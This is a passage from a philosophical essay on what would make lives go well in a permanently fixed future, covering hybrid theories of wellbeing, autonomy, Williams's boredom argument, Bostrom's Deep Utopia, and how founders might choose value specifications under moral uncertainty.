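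These views require people to enjoy something worthwhile, so they rule out two futures that cause trouble for simpler accounts. They exclude the future where people are delighted by their grey walls, because the walls are not worth enjoying, and the one where people are bored by their friends, because enjoyment is missing. But if enjoyment is required, it matters again whether it lasts.

Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, distinguishes two hybrid views of how much people's attitudes toward a good affect its value to them. On the radical view, the good and the attitude are both worthless alone. On the moderate view, each may have some value alone, and they have more in combination. Suppose a friendship is worth 10 to someone who fully enjoys it, and let e stand for how much she enjoys it, from 0 to 1. Its worth is 10 × e on one simple version of the radical view, and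 4 + 6 × e on one version of the moderate view.

| Her enjoyment of the friendship | Pure list view | Moderate hybrid | Radical hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (e = 1) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mostly faded (e = 0.3) | 10 | 5.8 | 3 |
| None (e = 0) | 10 | 4 | 0 |

On a hybrid view, a good's value need not be proportional to how much people enjoy it. Parfit wrote of goods that are "entirely devoid of pleasure", which leaves open whether a little pleasure is enough for a good to keep its full value. If so, partial adaptation would not reduce the good's value, and only a complete loss of interest would be a disaster.

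It also matters which attitude a hybrid view requires. Parfit mentions both taking pleasure in something and strongly wanting it, and a person can do one without the other. A man may take no daily pleasure in being able to see, yet want very much to keep his sight. Swedish lottery winners stayed more satisfied but were not clearly happier, so approval or desire may be more likely than enjoyment to last in a fixed future.

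Raising everyone's mood, as David Pearce proposes, would not solve the problem by itself. Hurka gives the example of someone who enjoys a massage while reading poetry she does not enjoy. A hybrid view requires her to take pleasure in the poetry itself. Kagan adds that the good itself should cause the enjoyment. People whose engineered cheerfulness had nothing to do with their friends or work would fail this test, unless the cheerfulness also made them enjoy their friends and work more.

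Hurka doubts that these views are really hybrids. He argues that pleasure in poetry is special because it fits its object, and that whether it fits doesn't depend on anyone's attitude. If so, we may be able to explain the examples by simply adding the value of the good to the value of the fitting response. A person who stopped enjoying a friendship would then lose only the value of the response, as in the moderate column, and we would have less reason to think the friendship had become worthless.

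Unpleasant feelings can be fitting responses too, as when someone regrets a failed project or feels ashamed of a malicious wish. If fitting responses have value, founders who removed every painful feeling might also remove something good for the inhabitants, though that loss could be justified.

People's attitudes may add some value to a good without needing any justification. Wall and Sobel (2025) argue in *Hybrid Goods* that a good such as friendship can get part of its value from its objective features and part from a person's simply favouring it. A specification of the future might secure worthy companions for everyone, but it could not settle in advance which of two equally kind neighbours a woman would prefer.

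### Beings with other natures

Philosophers wrote these lists with humans in mind, but the inhabitants of a fixed future might not be human. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common view is that a single account of wellbeing applies to every individual whose life can go well or badly, including animals and perhaps AI. Others argue that adults and children, or humans and other beings, need different accounts.

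Suppose founders create minds that are incapable of friendship and never feel lonely. If one list of goods, including friendship, applies to everyone, these minds permanently lack something good, however content they are. Founders who accepted that list would have a reason to create beings capable of friendship instead. A perfectionist could say that friendship isn't part of these minds' nature, so they lose nothing without it.

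The perfectionist's answer seems right for a solitary animal such as an octopus, whose nature nobody chose. But if designers made beings whose nature was to sort pebbles, a perfectionist would apparently have to say that sorting pebbles well was the best life for them. The same loophole allows founders to satisfy preferences by creating people who want very little. The perfectionist can close it by insisting that only some natures, such as rational ones, are worth developing, but that is a judgement about which lives are better, and the appeal to nature was supposed to explain such judgements.

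David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans" who have serious intellectual and moral goals but no emotions. Fanciullo thinks nothing could be good for them in the way that things are good for us, because nothing attracts them. Hooker's list suggests that knowledge could be, since he thinks important knowledge can benefit a person even if it brings her no pleasure. If so, a galaxy of Vulcans who understood nearly everything would be full of beings doing well in at least one respect, whereas on Fanciullo's view it would contain no wellbeing of the kind we have.

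### Choices within an order and a say over it

Hooker defines a person as autonomous to the extent that she has a variety of important options, chooses according to her own value judgements, and has thought about those judgements at least once. She can meet these conditions without being able to change the order she lives under. A doctor in a permanently fixed future could choose her speciality, her religion and whom to live with, all for reasons she had considered.

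However, Hooker adds that a person lacks autonomy if someone else controls her choices by controlling her value judgements. The method of lock-in therefore matters. One order might last because loyal machines defeat anyone who tries to overthrow it, and another because its designers make everyone approve of it. People might hate the first order and still run their own lives. Those under the second would probably be happier, but they would have less autonomy even if they never saw a guard, because the designers would control their judgements about what is worth doing.

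The boundary between control and ordinary influence is unclear. Hooker leaves open how far a person's value judgements must be formed autonomously, and he assumes his definition without defending it.

Having choices within an order is different from having a say over it. Imagine a city whose ruler never holds a vote but lets everyone live as they like, and a village that votes on everything but has only one kind of work. People in the city probably have more autonomy by Hooker's definition. Both the city and the village would fall short by Nussbaum's list, because it includes political participation as well as control over one's own life.

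It is hard to argue that a say over the order makes a large direct difference to each person's wellbeing. Among ten billion voters, one vote almost never changes anyone's options. It might help in other ways. For example, self-respect is on Fletcher's list, and it may be hard to keep in a society that treats everyone as permanently unfit to judge how it works. (Whether founders have the right to bind later generations is a separate question, since they might wrong people without making them worse off.)

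Joseph Raz, whom Hooker quotes, thinks that a relationship or commitment can be good for someone who did not choose it and could not leave it, as long as she controls how she engages with it and does so without resentment or self-hatred. Family ties are often like this, and a fixed order might be too. But founders who relied on Raz's account would be tempted to shape people's attitudes to guarantee that they felt no resentment, and the more they did this, the less control people would have over how they engaged with anything.

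A wide range of choices can also leave out what matters most. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a possible society that is broadly liberal but bans the most valuable goods, perhaps because people regard them as unnatural or as a threat to the order. Its members might choose freely among a thousand careers and have plenty of autonomy by Hooker's definition, but lack what would have done them the most good. If they had a say over the order, they could lift the ban.

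## Would an unchanging good world become boring or pointless?

People might lose interest in a fixed future even if it never stopped being pleasant. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that anyone who lived for ever would end up intolerably bored. His argument concerns very long lives, so it hardly applies to a fixed order that lasts for a million years if its inhabitants each live for eighty. He may also have been too pessimistic about very long lives. People might have nothing worth doing in a world where machines did everything better, but that could happen in a changing world too. Boredom may be useful, since a mind that could never be bored might repeat a single experience for ever.

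### Long lives and long-lasting orders

Boredom is a loss of interest, whereas hedonic adaptation is a loss of pleasure. The two often go together, but a biologist who is no longer thrilled to open a drawer of beetles may still be absorbed in studying them. A man who watches quiz show repeats every evening may find them pleasant without caring who wins. Raising everyone's mood would therefore not necessarily make anyone curious.

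Whether people run out of interesting things depends on how long each of them lives. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a culture contains enough music, science, games and places to interest one person for 500 years. Someone who lives for 80 years will die with 420 years' worth unexplored. Her great-grandchildren will too, even if nobody adds anything, because all of it is new to a newborn. In a million years, 12,500 such lives could follow one another without anyone running out. But someone who lived for 1,000 years would run out halfway through her life. An observer who watched all 12,500 lives might find them repetitive, but no inhabitant would see them all.

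### The Makropulos argument

Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father gave her an elixir of life. She is 337 in the play, though Williams gives her age as 342. She has become cold and indifferent, and says that in the end singing and silence are the same. She refuses to take the elixir again, and dies. Williams's diagnosis, as Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) explain in *Immortality and Boredom*, is that everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character had already happened to her.

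His argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of desire. A conditional desire is one that a person has only on the assumption that she will go on living. Someone who hopes to die soon may still want a painkiller. A categorical desire gives her a reason to go on living, as when she wants to see her daughter grow up or to finish a symphony. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has reason to go on living only if she has categorical desires.
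2. Over an endless life, her character either stays much the same or changes a great deal.
3. If it stays the same, only so many things can matter to her, and she will eventually exhaust them and become bored.
4. If it changes enough to give her new things to care about, her distant future will have too little to do with what makes her want to survive now.
5. Either way, she has no good reason to want to live for ever.

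Step 4 is easy to misread. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin take Williams to think that nobody can remain the same person without a stable set of categorical desires, and they doubt this. But Williams also makes a more modest point about what a person has reason to look forward to. Suppose a cellist learns that in 600 years she will have forgotten music and will care only about breeding pigeons. She might accept that the pigeon breeder will be her and still not see why she should look forward to that life.

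People change during ordinary lives too. A six-year-old boy who wants to drive trains may become an accountant who loves tax law, and it would be strange to tell him he has no reason to grow up. Gorman notes that critics often accuse Williams of demanding more of an immortal life than of a mortal one. The cellist's change might also be gradual. If she always had a reason to want the next ten years, she could live forever without reaching a point where she should stop, even though she never had a reason to want the whole of her endless life.

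Step 4 matters less to founders than step 3 because it concerns only what people have reason to want in advance, not whether their lives will actually go badly, as step 3 predicts. Even if the cellist has no reason to look forward to breeding pigeons, the pigeon breeder may have an excellent life. However, founders who fixed people's characters to prevent value drift would leave them no way to escape the boredom that step 3 predicts.

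### Pleasures that bear repeating

The philosopher John Martin Fischer rejects step 3. In a 1994 paper he distinguished self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. A woman who climbs a mountain to prove to herself that she can has no reason to climb it again once she has succeeded. But people go back to good food, music, sex and prayer throughout their lives. According to a 2020 summary on the blog Against Professional Philosophy, Fischer adds that people have to space such pleasures out and not repeat them mechanically. Someone who ate lobster at every meal would soon find it disgusting, but might keep enjoying it if they had it every August.

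Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. This is a good example of repetition without boredom, but it doesn't quite answer Williams. Lamont's desire for water was conditional on his being alive and getting thirsty, and few people would go on living for the sake of the next glass. Fischer's own example is a comfortable life with some good meals and beautiful music every week and great sex once a month, for ever. He agrees that this leaves out much of what people care about, and claims only that someone living this way would have a reason to prefer going on to dying. That seems plausible, though there is no evidence from anyone who has lived longer than a normal human lifespan.

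Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also think that people would always have new projects. They suspect that Williams and those who agree with him imagine a library with a large but limited number of books, which an immortal reader would eventually finish. Shelly Kagan expects that after billions of great paintings, another one would not be new in a way that could engage us. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that a painting gives us more than information, and that a person can return to a novel after fifty years and find things she missed. They think it would be even odder to say that one had already got everything out of friendship. They add that people keep writing novels and that new diseases keep appearing for doctors to cure.

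This last part of their reply assumes a changing world. In a fixed future, founders might have eliminated disease, and an institution that feared new ideas might have stopped people from writing new novels. The library really would have a limited number of books. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin concede that people might one day know all the fundamental truths of science, but say that applying them to economic, environmental and medical problems would still be interesting. A very good future might have few of these problems left. In such a world, repeatable pleasures and friendships would last better than projects.

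1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes another reply, that people might forget having satisfied their old desires and then satisfy them again. A man who forgot *Middlemarch* every two hundred years could reread it each time as if for the first time. If he forgot nearly everything, though, his life would begin to resemble a series of shorter lives.

### Does running out of novelty make people bored?

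Even if Fischer is wrong, and an immortal woman with a constant character would run out of new things that mattered to her, she might not be bored all the time. In *Immortality without boredom*, Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009) challenge the inference in step 3 from unchanging desires to unavoidable and pervasive boredom. They distinguish situational boredom, such as boredom with a dull lecture, which passes when the lecture ends, from habitual boredom, in which a person finds everything tedious, as Elina Makropulos does. Hearing the same operas too often might explain why she is bored by opera, but not why she is bored by everything else. They argue that a realistic psychology of how boredom arises gives no reason to think that an immortal would inevitably become bored.

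Everyday experience supports their view. Some teenagers are bored by everything although they have done little, and some ninety-year-olds are still interested in almost anything. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote Connie Rosati, who concludes that an extended life would be undesirable only for people who live in impoverished circumstances or who have narrow interests and are easily bored. But someone who is still curious at ninety might lose that curiosity after thousands of years.

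Gorman therefore defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion. Some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living for ever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This seems a fair warning to someone deciding whether to become immortal irrevocably, but it is less of a problem for a society that lets people stop. Elina Makropulos could refuse the elixir, and a society that offered long lives without forcing people to go on would let them find out whether they enjoyed it. A society that kept everyone alive regardless of their wishes would trap those who didn't.

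### Endless time

An immortal might also care about many things but never get round to any of them. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call this motivation-boredom. They quote the philosopher Todd May, who points out that an immortal would not have to choose between becoming a philosopher and a novelist, because there would always be time for the other. May also expects friendships to become less serious, since people would have less to lose. Martha Nussbaum likewise thinks we love people and work hard partly because we know we can't do so forever.

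Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that people who never aged or fell ill could still die in accidents, such as falling off a cliff. The longevity researcher Steven Austad calculated that they would live for 5,775 years on average. The risk of death would give them some reason to hurry, though perhaps not much. That lifespan is about 72 ordinary lifetimes, and people already put things off when they have only one. If people who never aged could also store copies of their minds, accidents would hardly matter.

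But people face deadlines other than death. A daughter is five for only a year, and a friend who needs help tonight can't wait until next century. These deadlines exist only because the world changes. If the same orchestra played the same symphony every Friday forever, a very long-lived person would lose nothing by missing it this week.

### Interestingness

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what life would be like in a "post-instrumental" world, where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose and people can alter their own nature. They could therefore abolish boredom. But Chace, in a review of the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes being bored from leading a boring life. His example is Peer in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who rewires his brain so that he delights in carving perfect chair legs. After carving hundreds of thousands of them, he is still delighted,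 but his life is extremely boring.

If an interesting life is good for a person even when she wouldn't miss it, interestingness belongs on an objective list of goods with friendship and knowledge. A hedonist has no reason to worry about Peer. Bostrom suggests that we may value interestingness because our ancestors learned more when they sought out new situations and challenges. The simulated agents with high aspirations similarly did better because dissatisfaction made them explore. This might explain the desire for novelty, but it doesn't settle whether novelty is still good for people who have nothing useful left to learn.

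It also matters whether an experience has to be new to the world or only to the person having it. If it only has to be new to the person, babies have the most interesting lives. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes Bostrom telling his audience that his lectures will probably never match the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. He thinks the greater sophistication of what adults do may compensate for this. Each new generation would have this kind of novelty even if the world never changed, but a person who lived for thousands of years might have less and less of it.

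A fixed future offers much less novelty if only things new to the whole culture count. A girl could still learn why the sky is blue, but she couldn't be the first to discover it. Bostrom expects this sort of interestingness to peak around the development of machine superintelligence. It might stay very high for a decade or so, then gradually fall below anything in recorded history, because people or machines would already have made the most important discoveries. Chace doubts this because every solved problem in the past revealed several new ones, and he suspects this will continue.

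The most demanding standard counts something as new only if it has never happened anywhere in the universe. If trillions of people live in a galaxy, one of them has probably already had a life very like yours. *Book review*, a LessWrong forum post about *Deep Utopia*, says Bostrom asks whether long lives and enormous populations would use up the opportunities to be interesting. The reviewer was left confused about what kind of interestingness he values. This standard seems far too strict as a measure of a person's own good, since a woman's first love affair isn't made worse for her by a stranger on a distant planet having once had one just like it.

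Some good things may not need to be new. Bostrom suggests that a reader might exhaust the interest of Shakespeare's works after a few decades of study, while someone's 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on her 200th birthday, may be as good as one she drank a century earlier. He also doubts that a civilisation that had stopped developing would be monotonous, and compares it to a kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns under fixed rules. The rules of chess, for example, have hardly changed for centuries, and people still play games that nobody has played before.

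*God mode is boring*, an essay on LessWrong, distinguishes monotony from a lack of happiness. It describes a hundred thousand monks in the deepest meditative bliss, where nothing worth telling as a story ever happens to them, and contrasts them with the healthy, educated islanders of Aldous Huxley's novel *Island*. Many people would find the monks' world of uniform bliss lacking. But the monks are not bored, and the complaint that nothing happens may be about the world as a whole rather than how well each monk is doing.

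### Purpose when nobody needs your help

In a post-instrumental world, people might have interesting lives and still feel that they were no use to anyone. Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the paid work, from deep redundancy, in which machines make even unpaid effort unnecessary. As examples of deep redundancy, Hammerton's (2024) review of Bostrom's book, *Deep Utopia*, describes tiny robots that could keep people fit while they slept and a machine that could edit knowledge directly into their brains. Parents might be redundant too. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes a robot nanny so good that parents would always do their children some harm by looking after them themselves.

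In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton. They give our lives their shape, and he wonders whether we would turn into contented blobs of pleasure without them. He thinks that people would still have several sources of purpose:

- **Games and challenges.** A golfer adopts an arbitrary goal and agrees to use only a golf club, although it would be easier to carry the ball to the hole. People could climb Everest under a similar rule, even if a machine could put them on the summit in a second.
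- **Other people.** Someone could pledge to be sad unless a friend reached the summit, which would give the friend a reason to climb.
- **Religion and tradition.** A robot can't fast on someone's behalf, and only a granddaughter can fulfil her grandmother's wish that her descendants remember her.

Astral Codex Ten finds the pledge a little gimmicky and doubts that sport would stay exciting. If a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she would lift, a competition would have little suspense. This worry is reasonable for watching sport but less convincing for taking part, since most people who run marathons do so knowing that they won't win and roughly how long they will take. The review prefers Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where the technology doesn't work, so that a climber who fell into a crevasse could really die. An order that allowed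 such zones would have to decide whether to rescue a climber who changed her mind after she fell.

Hammerton identifies two main reasons for Bostrom's optimism. One is that lives in such a world could be rich enough in pleasure, beauty and engaging challenges to make up for lacking some meaning. The other is that people may not need to be useful to have meaningful lives. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life is oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, which would be impossible if human effort achieved nothing. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good things around her.

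Hammerton finds Bostrom's discussion fascinating but incomplete. To show that pleasure and beauty could make up for lost meaning, Bostrom would need to say how much each counts, and he doesn't. We can't say whether a life with half as much meaning and twice as much pleasure is better until we know how to weigh the two. Hammerton also points out that Bostrom offers a theory on which life in utopia can be very meaningful but doesn't systematically defend it against rival theories.

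The gap matters more on some accounts of wellbeing than on others. For a hedonist, extra pleasure makes up for lost meaning if it exceeds the pleasure that meaning gave. On the preference satisfaction view, how much the gap matters depends on how strongly people want to be needed. Hooker's list of goods includes significant achievement but not meaning. Climbing Everest would still be difficult in a world with teleporters, so artificial challenges might fully provide that achievement. But a doctor who wanted to save lives and had none to save would lose something that climbing a mountain couldn't replace.

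*Book review* makes a different criticism, that Bostrom is too concerned with satisfying the values of people like himself. Some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and someone who lived for millions of years might feel very differently about needing a purpose. If so, founders who built a need for purpose into all future people could burden them with a dissatisfaction they would otherwise have outgrown.

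None of these difficulties requires an unchanging world. If machines did everything better, human effort would be just as redundant in a society that transformed itself every decade. And people in a village that had farmed the same way for ten thousand years would have plenty to do, and would go hungry if they didn't do it.

### Boredom as a safeguard

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that leaving a single value out of a specification of human values could destroy nearly all of the future's worth. One of his examples is a mind that has almost all human values but doesn't get bored with repetition. It might work out which experience is best, then replay it everywhere it could reach until the end of time.

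A small difference in value would be enough to make a mind repeat one experience forever. Suppose the mind scores one experience at 10 and another at 9.9. If it always picks the higher score, it will choose the first experience every time. If each repetition lowered an experience's score by 1 until the mind had done something else for a while, it would turn to the second experience straight away, then to others.

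In another essay from 2009, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not want variety just because it has to explore in order to learn. An efficient learner, he says, explores only while it might find something better, and stops once it is confident that it has found the best option. People are different, since someone who knows which song is her favourite will still want to hear others.

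The argument won't convince a hedonist, but for anyone who thinks that Peer's life lacks something, it is a reason to be careful about removing boredom from digital minds, which Shulman and Bostrom suggest as a way to make those minds' pleasures last. Boredom includes both an unpleasant feeling and a preference for variety, though, and designers might be able to keep the preference without the feeling. They would also have to say which differences count as variety, since a digital clock shows a new time every minute, yet nobody would think a future spent watching one was varied.

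Boredom can protect people from a monotonous life only if they can act on it. Bored inhabitants who could write new music, move away or start a new religion might keep their world interesting. In a world that forbade all this, boredom would only make them miserable.

### Static and kinetic utopias

H. G. Wells held that any acceptable ideal society needed variety and change. In *A Modern Utopia* (1905), he complained that earlier writers had described perfect and static states, in which one virtuous and happy generation followed another just like it, "until the Gods grew weary". He said a modern utopia had to be kinetic, a hopeful stage in a long ascent, and had to provide for people's initiative as well as their food, health and order.

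In Wells's joke, the gods get bored rather than the people, because only the gods have watched every generation. His more serious reason for wanting change was that Darwin had altered how people thought about the world. If living things and their circumstances keep varying, no arrangement will suit them for ever.

But Wells wanted some things to stay fixed. In his utopia, a single World State owns all the land and guarantees everyone a minimum standard of living. People experiment within this framework, and most of their experiments can fail without making anyone destitute.

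Chace prefers a more modest version of the same idea, Kevin Kelly's "protopia", in which everything is already very good and gets slightly better each day. A civilisation with finite resources could not keep improving for ever, but change without improvement takes far fewer resources. Songs, slang, recipes and styles of painting can keep changing as long as people take an interest in them, even if they get no better.

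### What would have to stay fixed?

A fixed goal such as the growth of knowledge need not bore anyone, because it leaves room for endless change. Boredom is a danger mainly when people live a long time and their culture stays the same.

| | Culture keeps changing | Culture stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| People live about 80 years | Nobody is likely to run out of new things | Old things are new to each child, but nobody makes a discovery |
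| People live for thousands of years | Depends on whether they can still take an interest in new things | They may have to rely on friendships and repeatable pleasures |

Founders could avoid combining very long lives with a fixed culture by keeping lifespans at their present length or by letting culture continue to change. But if an institution stopped new ideas out of fear and also ended ageing, perhaps out of kindness, its inhabitants could exhaust everything in their culture and still have thousands of years to live.

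## Which account should be fixed when nobody knows which is right?

Founders who write a value specification have to decide what to secure for the inhabitants, but philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. If the founders build everything around one account of wellbeing and it is wrong, people could be badly off for millions of years without knowing it. Lives that go fairly well on all three accounts would usually be a better choice, if such lives are possible. The case for them is weaker if the founders are confident in one account, or if doing fairly well on all three means giving up a great deal. Parts of the case also depend on comparing amounts of wellbeing across accounts, which may not make sense.

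### Agreement about familiar cases

The three accounts mostly agree about how to help people now, since health and education benefit people on all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this agreement is unsurprising and may not last. Philosophers test theories of wellbeing against intuitions about familiar cases, which most people share. The theories that remain popular therefore fit the familiar cases, but they can still differ enormously elsewhere, like curves that pass through the same few points. For example, y = x and y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) give the same values when x is 0, 1 or 2, but when x is 10, the first gives 10 and the second gives 730.

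A civilisation that can design its own inhabitants is very different from the familiar cases. Someone who had only seen cases where the accounts agree would not know whether minds in uniform bliss were well off.

### Common-sense utopia

Perhaps a rich and free society would be good enough on any account. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures. Science keeps advancing, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. On what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "easygoing liberalism", this future achieves most of what any future could.

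To test that claim, they measure how good a future is on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. "Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They set the values in between by comparing futures with gambles. For example, a future is worth 0.7 if it is exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 30 per cent chance of extinction. A "mostly-great" future is worth more than 0.5, and a "near-best" future, or eutopia, is worth more than 0.9.

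If common-sense utopia is not mostly great, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is at least as good as common-sense utopia for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit this is hard to believe. They also point out that taking a gamble can be wrong even if the gamble is better, since there may be moral reasons not to impose such risks on other people. They still conclude that common-sense utopia could fall far short of the best feasible future.

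They think so because such a society could easily make a serious mistake that nobody in it noticed. It might have the wrong idea of wellbeing, treat digital minds as property, or fill the world with near-identical lives when variety matters. Since farming began, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other great wrongs. These wrongs were often not obvious even to the victims. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect that an excellent future seems closer than it is because we raise our expectations after each improvement, as on the hedonic treadmill.

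If total wellbeing is what matters, common-sense utopia also wastes an opportunity by having too few people, but this makes nobody in it worse off. A mistake about wellbeing is more worrying for the inhabitants because it concerns how well their own lives go.

### Value as a product of factors

A single mistake could ruin an otherwise excellent future if a future's value is the product of several independent factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine scoring a future from 0 to 1 on factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, then multiplying the scores. In their example, a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Its average score is 0.78, but its value is only 0.021. If the 0.03 were 0.9, its value would be about 0.64.

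They also consider five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future is worth about 0.03, the future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and the future at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48. If we treat that last one as the best feasible future, fewer than 2 per cent of futures are at least half as good.

Individual lives can be a little like this. A woman with good friends, interesting work and severe depression has most of what makes a life excellent, but her life is probably far from excellent. Still, the model assumes what it illustrates, since averaging the same six scores would make that future worth 0.78. The factors may not be independent either. A society careful enough to treat digital minds well might also be careful about wellbeing, and very good futures would then be more common than the model implies.

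### Three specifications

Suppose founders can choose between three specifications, each designed for a different account of wellbeing. The happiness specification creates blissful minds, the wants specification creates people who get everything they want, and the goods specification creates people who have knowledge, achievements and friends. Using invented numbers, suppose each scores 1 on its own account and 0.1 on the other two. The founders could also divide their resources equally among the three, or create all-round lives that score 0.6 on every account.

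| What founders fix | Score on hedonism | Score on preference satisfaction | Score on the objective list | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness specification | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Wants specification | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Goods specification | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Resources divided equally | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All-round lives | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

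If the founders think each account is equally likely to be right, the expected value of each option is its average across the accounts. For each of the three specifications, that is (1 + 0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.4. Dividing the resources has the same expected value but a much better worst case, because a third of the future is certain to suit the correct account. All-round lives have a higher expected value and a better worst case than either.

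Dividing the resources makes the future as a whole safer, but not any particular inhabitant. Under the happiness specification, everyone has a life worth 1 if hedonism is true and 0.1 if it isn't. In the divided future, a third of people have lives worth 1 and the rest have lives worth 0.1, whichever account is true. A person who could be born into any part of it still has a one-in-three chance of a life worth 1 and a two-in-three chance of a life worth 0.1, a risk that only the all-round lives remove.

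The answer depends on whether lives worth 0.6 on every account are possible. Forethought offers some hope, suggesting that hedonists and people who care most about wisdom might agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. But the best way to produce value on each account could be very specialised. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the best experiences may be far better than nearly all others. In one survey they cite, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If the greatest possible bliss rules out thought, a life that combined bliss with other goods might score 0.05 on hedonism, even if it was happier than any life today.

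### Different assumptions

The ranking depends on the assumptions. In the table below, "one specification" means the specification designed for the account the founders think most likely.

| Assumption | One specification | Resources divided equally | All-round lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Value rises with the square root of the score | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
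| Value rises with the square of the score | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Founders are 60% confident in one account and 20% in each of the others | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| All-round lives score only 0.3 on each account | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Wellbeing is the product of all three scores | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Taking the square root of the scores represents diminishing returns, meaning that extra bliss adds less value when a future already contains a lot of it. Dividing the resources among the accounts is then better than devoting them all to one, because the first third given to each account does the most good. Squaring the scores represents increasing returns, which favour concentrating the resources, but Moorhouse and MacAskill consider increasing returns very implausible.

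William MacAskill and Christian Tarsney have developed a view with diminishing returns of this kind. According to Forethought's *The Saturation View*, most theories of how to value populations imply that the best use of a fixed stock of resources is a "monoculture" of replicas of a few kinds of being. *The Reified Referent* explains that, on the saturation view, an experience adds less value if many similar ones already exist, so a world of varied, excellent lives is better than a world of copies of the best life, even if the total wellbeing is the same. *The Reified Referent* objects that valuing variety could favour a wider range of good and bad feelings over tranquillity.

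The saturation view concerns how good the world is, not how good each life is for the person living it. A blissful woman is just as blissful if a billion others feel the same. If returns diminish only in this way, founders have a reason to divide their resources, but the reason isn't that any inhabitant would be better off.

The case for a specification designed for one account grows stronger as the founders become more confident in that account. If their confidence is p, the specification's expected value is 0.1 + 0.9p. This exceeds the all-round lives' value of 0.6 when p is above five ninths, or about 56 per cent. It exceeds the expected value of dividing the resources when p is above only one third. Founders choosing between the specification and division by expected value alone would commit the whole future to an account they thought 34 per cent likely, despite a 66 per cent chance that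 everyone's life would be worth 0.1. Many people would find that reckless and would accept a slightly lower expected value for a better worst case.

The last row of the table covers hybrid views, on which no account is right by itself. If wellbeing requires happiness, satisfied wants and objective goods together, and we multiply the three scores, a life designed for one account is worth 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, while an all-round life is worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22.

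### If there is no common scale

To average the scores, we have to assume that a point on one account is worth as much as a point on another. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) gives the example of one theory that measures value in "utils" and another that uses "micro-utils". Adding the figures would give the second theory far too much influence, just because its numbers are bigger. The paper also raises the possibility that some moral theories have no common scale.

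If we multiply every score on the objective list by 100, the goods specification averages (0.1 + 0.1 + 100) ÷ 3 = 33.4, while all-round lives average 20.4. The goods specification now ranks above all-round lives, although nobody's life has changed.

A related problem is fanaticism, in which a theory that hardly anyone believes determines what to do because the stakes are so high if it is true. For example, a theory with a 1 per cent chance of being right could add 10 to an option's expected value by scoring it at 1,000. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) proposes alternatives that limit the effect of extreme scores, such as choosing the option with the highest median. In the first table, the median is 0.1 for each specialised specification, 0.4 for the divided future and 0.6 for all-round lives. But using the median still means comparing scores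 from different accounts. If we multiply the objective list scores by 100, the happiness specification scores 1, 0.1 and 10, so its median of 1 beats that of all-round lives.

Under the weak Pareto principle, which *Accounting for Context* (2026) applies to moral uncertainty, we must rank one option above another if every theory does. All-round lives score 0.6 on every account and the divided future scores 0.4, so all-round lives are better even if the accounts share no common scale. The principle doesn't settle whether all-round lives are better than the happiness specification, because a hedonist would prefer the latter. Founders could count the accounts on each side, which would favour all-round lives by two to one, but this ignores how much is at stake on each account.

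Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much the choice of scale can matter when people are uncertain whether the value of a future has an upper limit. In their example, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 if there is no limit, and 0.8 on each of two views with a limit. With equal confidence in the three views, the average is about 0.53, so common-sense utopia barely counts as mostly great. However, averaging this way treats the difference between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every view.

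They think that is a mistake. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. On the view that value has no limit, this made the best feasible future vastly better. Someone who kept that future's value at 1 would have to give the unlimited view less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices about familiar amounts of good, just because the universe turned out to be bigger.

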